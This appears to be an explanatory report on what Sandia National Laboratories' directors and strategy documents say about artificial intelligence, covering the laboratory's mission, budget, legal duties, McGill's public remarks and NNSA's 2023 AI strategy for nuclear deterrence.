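# What the leaders of Sandia National Laboratories say about artificial intelligence

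## What Sandia is and who speaks for it

Sandia National Laboratories is a US government engineering laboratory. Its staff develop and maintain the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, such as the electronics that arm and fire them, and do research for other security agencies and the energy sector. Since 2020, its two directors, James Peery and then Laura McGill, have increasingly presented artificial intelligence (AI) as a priority for the laboratory and for national security. Their statements carry weight because the head of Sandia is one of three laboratory directors who must report every year on the condition of the country's nuclear weapons. Directors are also limited in what they can say because they work for a company that runs Sandia under a federal contract.

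### Mission, owner and operator

Sandia grew out of the effort to build the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Scientists at two other laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, design a weapon's nuclear explosive. Sandia's engineers design most of the other parts and make the explosive, firing system, safety devices and aircraft or missile work together. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Overview* (2026), the laboratory "develops, integrates, secures, assesses and sustains" the arsenal, so its work on a weapon continues for as long as the weapon is in service. Sandia says the first production unit of a recent product, the B61-13 bomb, was finished a year ahead of schedule.

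Sandia calls this weapons work "nuclear deterrence", after the policy of preventing attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. It is the largest of five programme portfolios. The other four cover new capabilities for the military and other national security agencies, nonproliferation and nuclear emergency response, the protection of energy supplies and other infrastructure, and basic science. Their output includes satellite sensors that monitor nuclear activity around the world and a hypersonic target vehicle for missile-defence tests.

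The federal government owns the laboratory and sponsors it through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semiautonomous agency inside the US Department of Energy (DOE). NNSA maintains the country's stockpile of nuclear weapons, handles nonproliferation, and supplies reactors to the Navy. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) puts the agency's request for fiscal 2027 at $32.8 billion, 29 percent more than Congress enacted for 2026.

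A private company, National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, runs Sandia day to day. It was a subsidiary of the manufacturer Honeywell when it took over from a subsidiary of the defence company Lockheed Martin on 1 May 2017 (Edwards, 2017). Sandia's director and staff are company employees, not civil servants. Honeywell has since split, and Honeywell Aerospace (2026) announced on 29 June 2026 that it had become an independent company. It is unclear which successor now owns Sandia's operator. In September 2026, Sandia's deputy director and chief operating officer still listed Honeywell International as the parent in slides for the New Mexico Legislature (Gibson, 2026). But the chair of the operator's board in 2025 was an executive of the aerospace business, which suggests that the contract may have gone to Honeywell Aerospace.

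### Money and staff

Gibson put Sandia's budget at $5.3 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. NNSA weapons work made up 55.3 percent of it, and Defense Department work outside nuclear deterrence made up 21.4 percent. The rest was split among the Defense Department's nuclear deterrence work, nonproliferation, other DOE offices and a mixed group of smaller customers, with no category above 7.3 percent.

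For fiscal 2025 Sandia National Laboratories published a higher total, $5.77 billion, which counts all funding, including construction and equipment. Sandia's actual spending that year was $5.24 billion. The $5.3 billion may be closer to the spending measure, so the difference between the two totals is not evidence of a cut of almost half a billion dollars. Sandia depends almost entirely on the government, with companies and other non-federal customers supplying only about one percent of its money in 2025. Of its five portfolios, nuclear deterrence takes 64.8 percent and basic science 1.6 percent, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *By the Numbers* (2026).

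None of these breakdowns lists AI separately. Machine learning work is part of the weapons, defence and science programmes, so readers cannot tell from the published budget whether spending reflects the priority that the directors give AI in speeches.

Sandia had 16,320 employees on 30 September 2025, of whom 12,915 worked in Albuquerque and 1,744 in Livermore. More than 2,200 held doctorates. The total had recently fallen. McGill (2025) put it at 16,695 in slides from August 2025, up more than 6,000 since 2011. The Albuquerque Journal's *Sandia director says ‘our impact today is real’* reported layoffs in the same year that the laboratory's spending reached a record. The directors have thus been promoting AI to a workforce that had just begun to shrink.

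### The director's duties

Sandia's head, whose title is Labs Director, is responsible for all of the laboratory's programmes. The U.S. Code requires the head of each of the three nuclear weapons laboratories to assess every year the safety, reliability and performance of each weapon type for which that laboratory is responsible. The commander of US Strategic Command, which would use the weapons in a war, makes a separate assessment.

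The process runs for most of a year. Workers at the Pantex Plant in Texas take apart at least one weapon of each type, and engineers test components and inspect material samples. Some tests combine stresses that a weapon would meet together in flight. A Sandia machine called the superfuge applies acceleration, spin, vibration and shock at once. McGill told Sandia Lab News (2025), the laboratory's staff newspaper, that hardware reacts differently under combined stresses and that such tests yield better data for checking computer models. The law also requires "red teams", which include experts from the other two laboratories, to challenge the findings.

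Each director then writes a report, which Sandia calls the annual stockpile assessment letter, and sends it by 1 December to the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Defense and Energy departments. The report must state whether the country needs an underground nuclear test to resolve any problem. The secretaries of Defense and Energy may add comments, but must pass the report to the president unchanged by 1 February, and the president must forward it to Congress by 15 March. If the president misses that date, the laboratory directors brief the congressional defence committees.

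McGill signed her first letter on 22 September 2025. She called the certification Sandia's most important responsibility and said she was "absolutely confident in the stockpile".

Among other things, the director has to state whether the "science-based tools and methods" behind the assessment are adequate. These tools include extensive computer simulation, because the United States has not carried out a nuclear explosive test since 1992. If the assessment comes to rely on machine-learned models, the director would have to say whether those are adequate too. Outsiders would not see that statement, because the law requires the submissions to the president and Congress to be classified.

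### What a contractor may tell Congress

Two sets of rules with opposing effects govern what the director tells legislators. The first protects candour. Under the U.S. Code's *Advice to President and Congress regarding safety, security, and reliability*, nobody, including presidential appointees, may stop a laboratory director from giving professional views to the president or Congress. The protection covers views on the condition of the stockpile and on the "capabilities and infrastructure" that support it, which is broad enough to include supercomputers and, arguably, AI. The law does not affect the administration's internal budget process.

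The second set concerns money. The government reimburses the company for the allowable costs of running Sandia, and under the Federal Acquisition Regulation a contractor cannot charge the government for attempts to influence legislation. DOE makes an exception for its laboratories. Under the Department of Energy's *Lobbying and political activity costs*, the governing rule, a contractor may bill for giving members of Congress and their staff information or expert advice, on these conditions:

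- A member, a staff member or DOE's contracting officer must have asked for it.
- It must be factual, technical or scientific, and must relate directly to the contract or to proposed legislation.
- The contractor must tell the recipient that it is not presenting DOE's views.
- Travel costs count only if a member of Congress has signed a written request beforehand.

Congress adds another restriction through its spending laws. The Department of Energy's *Implementation of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026) requires every contract that uses that year's funds to include a clause in which the contractor agrees to spend none of the money, "directly or indirectly", on influencing pending legislation or appropriations. The clause exempts communications with members of Congress that federal criminal law permits.

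In 2015 Sandia's previous operator, Lockheed Martin's Sandia Corporation, paid $4,790,042 to settle allegations that it had broken these limits by using federal funds to lobby for a renewal of its contract, according to the Department of Justice's *Sandia Corporation Agrees to Pay $4.7 Million to Resolve Allegations* (2015). It admitted no wrongdoing. Its representative told Courthouse News that the company had believed the costs were allowable, but conceded that it had "acted too early and too independently".

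If a committee asks, a director can therefore explain what AI does for weapons engineering, how far the staff trust it and what computers it needs. Using contract money to campaign for an AI bill or a larger AI appropriation would break the rules. In practice the two are hard to separate, since a favourable technical account of a programme also helps the case for funding it.

### Peery and McGill

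James Peery holds a doctorate in nuclear engineering and in 1990 started at Sandia, where he wrote physics simulation codes for massively parallel computers. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *James S. Peery*, he later held senior posts in weapons research and computing at Los Alamos and Sandia, and ran national security research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. He was Labs Director from 1 January 2020 until he retired at the end of April 2025.

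Laura McGill is an aerospace engineer who spent more than 30 years in the defence industry, most recently as a head of engineering in the missile business of the arms maker Raytheon. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Laura McGill*, she joined Sandia in January 2021 as deputy director for nuclear deterrence and chief technology officer. She became its 17th director on 1 May 2025.

### AI becomes federal policy

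McGill took over as the Department of Energy, which pays for most of Sandia's work, was making AI a national cause. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had begun to compare AI to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Sources date the comparison to either February or March 2025. February is correct, and Wright made the comparison at least three times within a week. On 24 February, he told reporters at Los Alamos that "now AI is the next Manhattan Project", according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*. The next day, during his visit to Sandia, he spoke in Albuquerque of "a second Manhattan Project coming", as Grover (2025) reported. On 28 February, he repeated the idea at an event with OpenAI at Oak Ridge. The March date probably comes from the Oak Ridge event. The Department of Energy's *Secretary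 Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) carries the February date, but according to Rigzone's *USA Energy Sec Says We're at the Start of a New Manhattan*, the statement went online on Saturday, 1 March.

Wright used the Manhattan Project comparison to urge the United States to win a race. At Los Alamos he said it would be "equally harrowing" for the country to come second in AI, and he wanted the laboratories to work at high speed. In Albuquerque, Grover wrote, Wright also credited Sandia with the first investigations into AI. That claim is hard to reconcile with the usual history of the field, which starts with university and industry researchers in the 1950s. McGill later used the Manhattan Project comparison herself.

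On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a national programme led by DOE to speed up science with AI. Its stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. DOE's 17 national laboratories are to work with companies and universities to build a single platform that links supercomputers, AI systems and quantum computers to scientific instruments. The announcement, which Los Alamos National Laboratory republished as *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), lists three fields of work: energy, basic discovery and national security. The security work includes AI systems "to ensure the safety and reliability of the U.S. nuclear stockpile", which nearly describes Sandia's own job.

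Wright put the department's under secretary for science, Darío Gil, in charge of the mission, rather than the head of NNSA. Sandia's leaders therefore answer to NNSA for weapons but look to another part of DOE for direction on the government's main AI programme. In *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, Horwath (2026) reported in July that the two New Mexico laboratories would lead 13 of the mission's projects.

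### Where the leaders' views are on record

Outsiders can follow what Sandia's leaders think about AI through three kinds of public record. Speeches, interviews and articles show which uses of AI a director chooses to mention, and how often, to an audience that cannot hold Sandia to the details. Strategy documents, and the internal leaders who carry them out, show what Sandia has committed itself to and under what conditions, such as the checks a model must pass before engineers rely on it. Testimony, briefings and reports to funders show how Sandia wants those funders to see it. None of these records covers classified work, which could be a large part of what Sandia's staff do with AI, since the laboratory spends most of its budget on nuclear weapons.

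## What Peery and McGill have said in public

### Peery, 2020 to 2025

In his first week as director, in January 2020, James Peery told staff meetings in New Mexico and California that the United States was in an innovation race with many countries, significantly China. He thought American research was held back by growing bureaucracy and by a "fear of failure" that discouraged technical risks, even though much of science advances by trial and error. According to Sandia Lab News' *Peery's vision for Labs' future*, he had told the panel that interviewed him for the job that he would try to remove some of these obstacles. His six priorities for the next three months were mostly managerial, and included pay and benefits, trust across the laboratory, a vacant senior post and the schedule of the W80-4, a warhead for a new cruise missile. The article does not mention AI.

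Peery repeated the theme outside the laboratory on 15 January. He said it was critical for the nation to stay ahead in a "race for innovation" (Associated Press, 2020). He mentioned military conflict and the growing threat of natural and man-made disasters, and said Sandia was running out of room to expand. This report also contains nothing about AI, which was less odd then than it would be now because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022.

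His later appearances are harder to excuse on those grounds, but the accounts of them give little detail. On 4 October 2023 he joined Jill Hruby, then the head of NNSA, and the directors of Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore at Livermore to discuss NNSA strategy. More than 1,200 people attended in person or by livestream and could ask the panel questions. Sandia National Laboratories' *Labs directors talk NNSA strategy, opportunities and risks* (2023), a short notice of the event, contains no remarks by Peery and doesn't mention AI, though he may well have discussed it.

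*Nuclear Security Lab Directors Spotlight Workforce and Infrastructure Needs* (Ambrose, 2024) gives a fuller account of the Nuclear Deterrence Summit, an annual conference in Washington, where the same three directors spoke early in 2024. Peery worried about employees who leave after three to seven years, and about rents in Livermore and crime in Albuquerque. He also discussed the Sandia plant that makes radiation-hardened chips for nuclear weapons. Its chips have features of 350 nanometres, compared with 3 in a current iPhone. He said weapons do not need the newer technology, but the plant was decaying and "we're running it to failure". As Ambrose reported it, Peery based his case for investment on people and buildings, not AI.

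The first mention of AI in Peery's record is from January 2025, when NNSA gave him its highest honorary award and credited him with driving advances in hypersonics, AI, advanced manufacturing, cyber defence and radar. In his reply, printed in Sandia Lab News (2025), he thanked the workforce and spoke of science and engineering in general. He named AI himself in *A letter from the Labs Director* (Peery, 2025), which introduced the 2025 issue of *Labs Accomplishments*, Sandia's annual review of its work. He listed it with digital engineering, hypersonics, quantum computing, energy resilience and global partnerships, but called only the nuclear deterrent "paramount".

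### McGill's first press conference

Laura McGill was already handling AI as Peery's deputy. On 18 February 2025, she and a colleague led a staff meeting on nuclear deterrence. The meeting covered microelectronics, production, infrastructure problems and several other topics before ending with a look ahead at digital engineering and AI for weapons work, according to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia’s capabilities touted at nuclear deterrence all-hands meeting* (2025).

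McGill gave the subject much more weight on 14 May 2025, two weeks after she became director, when she met reporters at Kirtland Air Force Base in Albuquerque. Sandia National Laboratories had invited them, in *Sandia Labs’ new director to discuss outlook and future economic impact*, to hear her vision for the laboratory and new figures for construction spending, which was to be up to $5 billion over ten years. The most detailed account is *Efficiency first* (Buntz, 2025), in a research trade magazine. McGill began with Sandia's weapons work. She said a nuclear weapon had to work when the president authorised its use and at no other time.

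She then said that "Sandia is really leaning into AI" and agreed with Energy Secretary Chris Wright that this was a "Manhattan Project moment". Wright had used the comparison to argue that the country must not come second. McGill applied it more narrowly, to "the urgency of bringing AI into the national security space", and neither Buntz nor the magazine Aerospace America quotes her naming a rival. She was repeating Wright's phrase, and his department funds Sandia, so it is hard to tell how much of the urgency was her own.

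McGill's main practical argument for AI was efficiency. She said it helps Sandia make better decisions, deliver better solutions and be "more efficient stewards of taxpayer dollars". The published accounts include no estimate from her of the time or money saved. Buntz mentions that Sandia had just helped the Department of Energy save $439 million through a shared purchasing programme, but he does not connect that saving with AI.

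Her most specific technical example was the search for new materials. She said Sandia was using powerful computers and AI algorithms to find leads on materials that "maybe haven't been invented yet", meaning alloys and other metals with particular properties that the nuclear deterrent or other programmes need. Aerospace America reported that she also described, in the question session, computer models that draw on data from past underground nuclear tests. Sandia uses the models to understand what happens in a nuclear detonation and, eventually, to develop materials that can survive one.

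Using AI to suggest materials is fairly low-risk. If an algorithm proposes a poor alloy, engineers lose time but should find the fault when they make and test a sample. A model that helps decide whether an existing weapon is still reliable would need much stronger checks, because the United States no longer tests its nuclear weapons by detonating them. McGill did not draw this distinction in the remarks reporters published.

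### The claim that AI's risks are manageable

McGill acknowledged that AI has "risks and constraints", but said that "they are actually manageable" and that "we don't shy away from the complexity. We engineer the solutions."

Neither account of the press conference reports McGill naming any risks of AI, such as false answers, leaks of sensitive information, or models that fail on cases unlike their training data. The only safeguard she described was SandiaAI Chat, the laboratory's internal chatbot, which she called "isolated" and which gives employees access to "curated lab information". Isolation helps keep Sandia's data away from outsiders, and curation may improve the answers because the chatbot can draw on selected documents. Engineers still need another way to check whether an answer is right, and McGill is not quoted on testing, human review or limits on use. Isolating a chatbot also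 doesn't make an algorithm that proposes new alloys more reliable.

McGill's claim is therefore an assurance, and her published remarks give little reason to accept or reject it. She may have said more at the press conference, but no recording or transcript appears to be public, and some of the reporters who attended were interested in other subjects. Exchange Monitor's *Despite B-52 cost breach, W80-4 will ‘stay the course,’ Sandia director says* (2025), for example, deals with whether cost overruns on a bomber would delay the W80-4. Sandia's engineers have long experience of checking computer models against experiments, which makes "we engineer the solutions" more plausible from McGill than from most executives. But she had just set out an exacting standard for a nuclear weapon, and she did not explain what would have to be proved about an AI tool before it could help meet that standard.

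### Energy and water

McGill was more concrete about AI's electricity use. In an interview with the Albuquerque Journal on the day of the press conference (*Sandia Labs director*, 2025), she said that the nation needed to embrace AI and that Sandia worked on "both sides of the problem": better algorithms, and ways to run them on less energy. She saw three ways to reduce AI's demand for electricity.

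- **Algorithms.** Sandia's specialists were experimenting with designs that need less energy.
- **Computing infrastructure.** Her example was a cooling system that Sandia is helping a Minnesota company, Maxwell Labs, to develop. Lasers normally heat what they hit, but light of a particular frequency can cool a suitably matched material, and the company wants to use this effect on computers.
- **Neuromorphic processors.** These chips imitate the way the brain works and use less power than ordinary ones.

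She then acknowledged that neuromorphic processing, one of her three routes, is not really directly applicable to AI work, though experts can study it for possible uses there. The laser system was also at an early stage. The cover of the 2026 *Labs Accomplishments* shows a machine that Sandia "will use" to build experimental cooling plates for testing.

Data centres also need large amounts of water, which is scarce in New Mexico. McGill said that companies should build them where there is water, but added that Sandia has less expertise in that area. She admitted limits more readily here than when discussing the risks of AI itself, perhaps because the reporter asked about specific problems.

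In the same interview she said she wanted her time as director to be known for speed. Sandia had lost some of its ability to respond quickly after the Cold War, when its work shifted towards maintaining existing weapons, and it now had to "accelerate". She thought her years in industry would help, because she knew the digital tools and the ways of organising people to deliver complex systems. AI was one of several means to the speed she wanted.

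### What she told the staff

McGill also spoke to Sandia's employees in Albuquerque that day and in California on 21 May. In *New Labs Director Laura McGill discusses future with workforce, media*, Beherec (2025) summarised her plan as focusing on Sandia's role as integrator of nuclear weapon systems while "further embracing" advances in science, including AI.

The longer report, Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director shares priorities, answers questions at town halls*, lists AI among several investments, along with advanced manufacturing, digital engineering, facilities and IT. Most of the article is about systems integration, critical thinking and careful spending. McGill told the California audience that to stay ahead of threats, "we have to do things that are more aggressive, balancing the risk". She was talking about the laboratory's work in general, not AI in particular.

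Neither staff article includes the Manhattan Project comparison. McGill may have kept the stronger language for reporters, or the staff newspaper may have left it out. The recordings would show which, but Sandia makes them available only to its employees.

### Efficiency and jobs

Sandia cut about 400 jobs in 2025, while McGill was arguing for efficiency. In August she expected "no further job losses", according to Exchange Monitor's *Sandia lab director says earlier layoffs make further job losses unlikely* (2025). She discussed the cuts again on 9 January 2026, at a news conference on Sandia's economic impact. The Albuquerque Journal's *Sandia director says ‘our impact today is real’ as lab hits new* reported that about 300 of the 400 employees had left voluntarily and the other 100 had limited-term posts. Total staff fell by more than 400, from 16,915 to 16,320 in a year. McGill said the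 reductions "made us stronger" because they brought costs into line. The Journal's article does not mention AI, and nothing McGill has said suggests that AI caused the cuts.

Later that month McGill's name came up at the 2026 Nuclear Deterrence Summit. She co-chairs an effort to create a "digital thread", a secure link between the requirements, models, simulations and factory data for a weapon across NNSA's sites. Wilden reports in *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform As Key To* that panellists discussed how AI and new data centres could make the thread work in practice. The three laboratory directors, as a group, also expected AI-enabled analysis to replace some duplicate safety reviews where the hazards allow it. Wilden quotes the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, but not McGill.

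McGill's fullest comments on AI and employment came in a breakfast talk to the Economic Forum of Albuquerque, a business group. The Albuquerque Journal says only that the talk was on a Wednesday, but the forum's *Meeting Recordings* lists it as 25 February 2026, under the title "Envisioning the Future: Sandia Labs' Innovations". The forum had advertised AI as the first of several topics, but the newspaper led with McGill's prediction that Sandia would have quantum computing "scalable to real problems" in less than ten years.

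McGill said that overhead costs were rising and that AI was helping with procurement, contracts and building maintenance. This work is much smaller in scale than a Manhattan Project, but its savings are fairly easy to measure. A Sandia spokesman told the paper by email that some of the laboratory's AI work supports nuclear deterrence.

McGill also said that Sandia was working with technology companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia. She said the companies were interested because Sandia's problems today are the ones "that industry is going to want to solve in the future". Nvidia's chips are widely used for AI, but the remark is weak evidence of a partnership on AI because it comes in the middle of a passage on quantum computing in the Albuquerque Journal's *Quantum will be ‘scalable to real problems’ within a decade, says Sandia*.

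McGill said she did not "really see" AI as a near-term threat to jobs at Sandia. She said the mix of skills would change a little over time, but for now AI was mostly making people more productive. She expected the workforce to shrink slightly as people left voluntarily, while hiring continued.

McGill's view is compatible with the 2025 cuts, for which she gave a different reason, but it is hard to test. If AI reduces the work in contracts or procurement, Sandia could use the gain to do more, or it could leave some vacancies unfilled. From outside, leaving them unfilled would look like the slow decline she predicted. She presented both the cuts and the AI tools as ways to make the laboratory more efficient, so employees might reasonably want to know how many vacancies it plans to fill, and where.

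### From May 2026

After a year in the job, McGill told the staff newspaper, Sandia Lab News, that her priorities were for Sandia to build the science and engineering that serve deterrence, deliver faster in all its programmes, and prepare for future threats. *Looking ahead and reflecting on the past*, the newspaper's article, paraphrases her as adding that new applications of AI and more mature quantum computers and sensors were important elements of that future.

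McGill's July 2026 letter for the 250th anniversary of American independence, *A letter from the Labs Director*, does not mention AI. She wrote about Sandia's history, its people and its duty to the nation. She named no other current technology either, so the omission is weak evidence of her priorities. Apart from comments on the Genesis Mission, she does not appear to have made any substantial public remarks on AI between that letter and early December 2026.

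### The two directors compared

The fairest comparison is between their letters in *Labs Accomplishments*, which they wrote for the same purpose. In *A letter from the Labs Director*, McGill (2026) listed AI with cybersecurity, energy security and global partnerships, much as Peery had done a year earlier. She described the deterrent as "central" rather than Peery's "paramount". The two letters alone give no sign that the laboratory's attitude to AI had changed.

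In speeches and interviews, McGill has argued for AI at length, and there is no comparable passage by Peery. Some of this difference must be due to the record, which is short for Peery and lacks his words from the 2023 forum. Some is due to timing. Peery took over almost three years before ChatGPT was released, and McGill took over when the energy secretary was already promoting AI as a national cause. Sandia's work with AI may have changed less than what its directors said about it. Two weeks into her term, McGill told reporters that employees had been using SandiaAI Chat "for quite some time", so the tool dates from Peery's time as director, when she was his deputy.

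In his published remarks, Peery does not discuss whether engineers can rely on AI, and McGill has offered only the assurance she gave in May 2025. Both have urged Sandia to take more risks, Peery by tolerating failure in research and McGill by acting more aggressively, but neither was speaking about AI in particular.

Peery was more explicit than McGill about foreign competition. He named China in his first week, though as a rival in technology generally. McGill has talked about urgency and outpacing threats, but she doesn't name a competitor in the published accounts of her remarks on AI. In the report of her Economic Forum talk, the reporter mentions China, but in connection with quantum computing.

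## What strategy documents and internal leaders say

McGill told reporters that AI's risks are manageable, but did not explain how Sandia would manage them. A better explanation appears in a strategy for using AI in nuclear weapons work, which specialists from Sandia and the other two weapons laboratories helped NNSA write two years earlier. Sandia has since set up its own AI board and investment area, and some of the people in charge now warn staff that moving too slowly is dangerous.

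### The 2023 strategy

*Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy 2023* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023) sets out the strategy of Advanced Simulation and Computing, the NNSA programme that develops computer models of nuclear weapons. It lists nine contributors from Sandia, but neither Peery nor McGill is among them.

Some of the nine had worked on AI for years. In *Sandia's Trusted Artificial Intelligence Strategic Initiative*, Feddema (2021) reported that 126 of Sandia's internally funded research projects, or 28 percent, focused on AI or made significant use of it in fiscal 2021. The figure for 2020 was 80, or roughly 20 percent, but it included only projects with a significant AI focus, so the real growth was probably smaller than these figures suggest. Oldfield (2022) presented an earlier NNSA machine-learning strategy with many of the same uses. Peery was director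 throughout, but his published remarks from those years do not mention AI.

The 2023 strategy has four areas of investment: applying AI together with weapons designers and factories, basic research on machine learning, a shared data infrastructure, and the workforce. Ahrens and colleagues expect uses at every stage of a weapon's life:

- **Discovery.** Models predict how materials will behave, which could help researchers find safer high explosives, for example.
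- **Design.** Fast approximations of simulations let designers compare many more options for reliability, cost and ease of manufacture.
- **Manufacturing and certification.** Software screens parts for defects, much as it helps doctors read medical scans.
- **Maintenance and surveillance.** Engineers compare data from a weapon with its "digital twin", a computer model of the same item. Language models with access to classified records help them trace the cause of a defect.

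McGill's example of searching for new alloys belongs to discovery.

The expected benefits include "outpacing competitor-nation programs", though the strategy names no country.

### Why commercial methods are not enough

Technology companies train their models on huge amounts of internet data. The weapons laboratories have data from relatively few full-scale experiments and from a limited set of underground tests that they cannot add to. Ahrens and colleagues estimate that an accurate enough model typically needs tens of thousands to millions of training samples.

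Errors are also more serious for NNSA than for a shop, which can tolerate a model that recommends the wrong product to one customer in twenty. NNSA often needs small quantities of unique parts, and the failure of a single component can be catastrophic. Because much of the data is secret, the laboratories cannot simply give it to a commercial service.

The strategy offers two main ways around the shortage of data. One is to build the laws of physics into a model and its training, so that it has less to learn from examples. The other is to add simulation results to the experimental data, but a model trained this way can also learn the simulation's mistakes, and so might match the simulation perfectly while being wrong about the weapon.

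### What a thousandfold speed-up means

Ahrens and colleagues report that surrogate models, which are fast machine-learned approximations of slow physics simulations, have run "up to three orders of magnitude faster" with "only limited degradation in accuracy". At best, a simulation that takes 1,000 hours of computing would take about one hour.

That is the time needed to run a finished surrogate. Engineers first have to run the slow simulation many times to train the surrogate and test it. If they need 200 runs for training and 20 for testing, at 1,000 hours each, they spend 220,000 hours before they can use the surrogate. Comparing 10,000 designs then brings the total to 230,000 hours, against 10 million by direct simulation. This reduces computing time by a factor of about 43, not 1,000. With fewer than about 220 designs, the surrogate would use more computing time than it saved.

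The 20 test runs show how far the surrogate departs from the simulation on cases outside its training data. Whether the error is acceptable depends on the job. A two percent error may not matter when designers are discarding poor options, but it could be far too large for a part with a one percent safety margin. The surrogate may also fail on a design unlike any in its training data, and testing it on designs similar to that data would not reveal this.

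Engineers must still verify that the original simulation solves its equations correctly, validate its results against physical experiments, and estimate how far off those results may be. If they use a surrogate, they must also estimate the error it adds.

### The condition for trust

NNSA already checks its simulations this way, and according to Ahrens and colleagues, much of industry is less rigorous. They wanted to combine these checks with newer work on bias in AI and on whether people can interpret and explain a model's predictions. They write that until the laboratories solve these problems, AI may support high-consequence decisions only in uses that engineers have validated or with a human in the loop.

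This is much more useful than McGill's assurance, because outsiders can compare it with what Sandia does. Of the two options, validating a use is more demanding, because engineers have to show that the model is accurate enough for that particular job. Putting a human in the loop only requires a person to take part, which gives little protection if that person has no time to check the model's answers or cannot tell good ones from bad. The strategy does not define adequate review or say who will decide that the open problems have been solved. It is also an investment plan for one NNSA programme, and Sandia may have stricter internal rules.

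BANYAN, Sandia's generative AI institute, says in an entry about a patent application from February 2025 that large language models are "prone to producing incorrect information", which makes them hard to use for high-consequence decisions.

No newer public strategy appears to have replaced the 2023 document, which the agency released on 11 March 2024. The page that presents it, NNSA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy 2023* (2024), was still online in 2026. On 1 December 2025 NNSA (2025) announced a request for information on "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security", and in July 2026 ExchangeMonitor's *Gil* (2026) reported that the agency would pursue its own AI research within the Genesis Mission. Neither step is a new strategy, and neither withdraws the condition on high-consequence decisions.

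### Sandia's board, money and projects

Sandia has an "AI Board of Directors", separate from the board of the company that runs the laboratory. Its themes are awareness, readiness and advantage. According to Sandia News' *AI and Computing*, the board has produced a vision, goals and governance for AI across the laboratory, and a website with guidance and training. The governance rules do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rules repeat the 2023 condition.

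Tina Nenoff, a Sandia Fellow, leads the laboratory's AI strategy. In Sandia Lab News' *What Sandians are saying about the future of AI at work*, she said that senior leaders had created an AI investment area for fiscal 2026, but she did not give its size. The area's first aim is a "minimum viable capability", meaning a basic set of tools that staff can use in important work. They include SandiaAI Chat and a Sandia toolkit, as well as access to an OpenAI model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that researchers from all three weapons laboratories would share that model.

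In the second half of 2026, Sandia appointed Rob Leland as its first chief AI officer. It described his job as making sure that Sandia implements AI "rapidly and responsibly".

NNSA funds a separate set of projects through a programme that Sandia's newspaper has given two names. In the article on AI at work, Nenoff calls it "AI for National Security". Sandia Lab News' *Early-career engineers leading an AI project for nuclear deterrence* and a later article on a technology exhibition call it "AI for Nuclear Security". The second name is better supported, since *Early-career engineers* also lists the projects that received funding. Neither name refers to AI4ND, which is both the title of the 2023 strategy and the name of an initiative inside Sandia. Dan Turner leads that initiative and works to speed up the use of AI across the weapons programme, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Daniel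 Z. Turner*.

Sandia leads five of the nine projects on the list, including work on ceramics, battery testing and AI agents for 3D-printed products, and is a partner in the other four. Three engineers with less than five years at Sandia proposed one of the projects it leads. They want an AI assistant to find formatting errors and missing values in the digital definition of a part before they cause delays. A second tool would flag sensitive information before the file goes to the classification office. A person will still make the decision in the normal classification review.

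The three weapons laboratories have begun building the shared infrastructure that the 2023 strategy called for. They have a prototype of a "federated" model, which learns from data at all three sites while each laboratory keeps control of its own data.

### "Trusted AI" and "secure AI"

Sandia's public AI page has a graphic of its "AI Strategic Focus Areas" above a short introduction. In a copy from February 2026, Sandia National Laboratories' *Artificial Intelligence at Sandia*, the introduction describes "ground-breaking work in trusted AI, computing co-design, and scientific machine learning". Computing co-design means developing hardware and software together. The introduction in a copy from June, Sandia National Laboratories' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, is identical except that it has "secure AI" instead of "trusted AI". The October copy also has "secure AI". The February copy comes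 from a different web address, so it may be an older page that Sandia left online.

A secure system prevents data leaks and keeps attackers out, while a trusted system, as the 2023 strategy uses the word, also gives answers that engineers have good reason to believe.

In *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (2024), Sandia's Acquesta wrote that the NNSA laboratories consider trusted AI necessary for their national security work. Sandia still used the term in June 2026, in the headline of the Sandia Lab News article *Sandia showcases trusted AI solutions at AI+ Expo* (2026), which also uses "secure AI". The new wording on one web page is therefore poor evidence of a change in policy.

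### "Not taking a risk is a risk"

Sandia held a summit on 17 and 18 March 2026 to help employees in nuclear deterrence use more AI. More than 600 people took part in person or online. The programme included 15 courses and seminars, an "AI Genius Bar" where staff could question specialists, and demonstrations by Nvidia and the software company Palantir.

The speakers wanted to move faster. Nenoff said that planning for "two peer adversaries" required a very different approach, and that AI would allow faster production. She did not name the adversaries, but American officials usually mean Russia and China. Chrisma Jackson, a director in nuclear deterrence, said that timelines were shortening and that "not taking a risk is a risk". Sandia Lab News' *Sandia accelerates AI innovation for nuclear deterrence* says she was referring to people who might be reluctant to use AI in their work.

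The 2023 condition would not forbid most of the uses that Sandia's leaders describe, although the slogan, taken alone, seems to contradict that year's caution. Brad Boswell, an associate Labs director for weapons modernisation, looked forward to never writing reports again. The assistant for part definitions looks for clerical mistakes. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA introduces AI flight test vehicle* (2026) describes Aires Tide, a test vehicle that NNSA developed with AI and unveiled in June 2026, as a proof of concept. Engineers can find faults in such a vehicle by flying it. In work like this, refusing to try AI may well be riskier than trying it.

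Sandia says it has a tool that inspects ceramic components for the weapons programme, replacing a slow process. If the tool misses a crack, a bad part could go into a weapon unless a later check catches the flaw. Under the 2023 condition, Sandia would have to validate the tool for that job or have a person review its results, and it may well do both.

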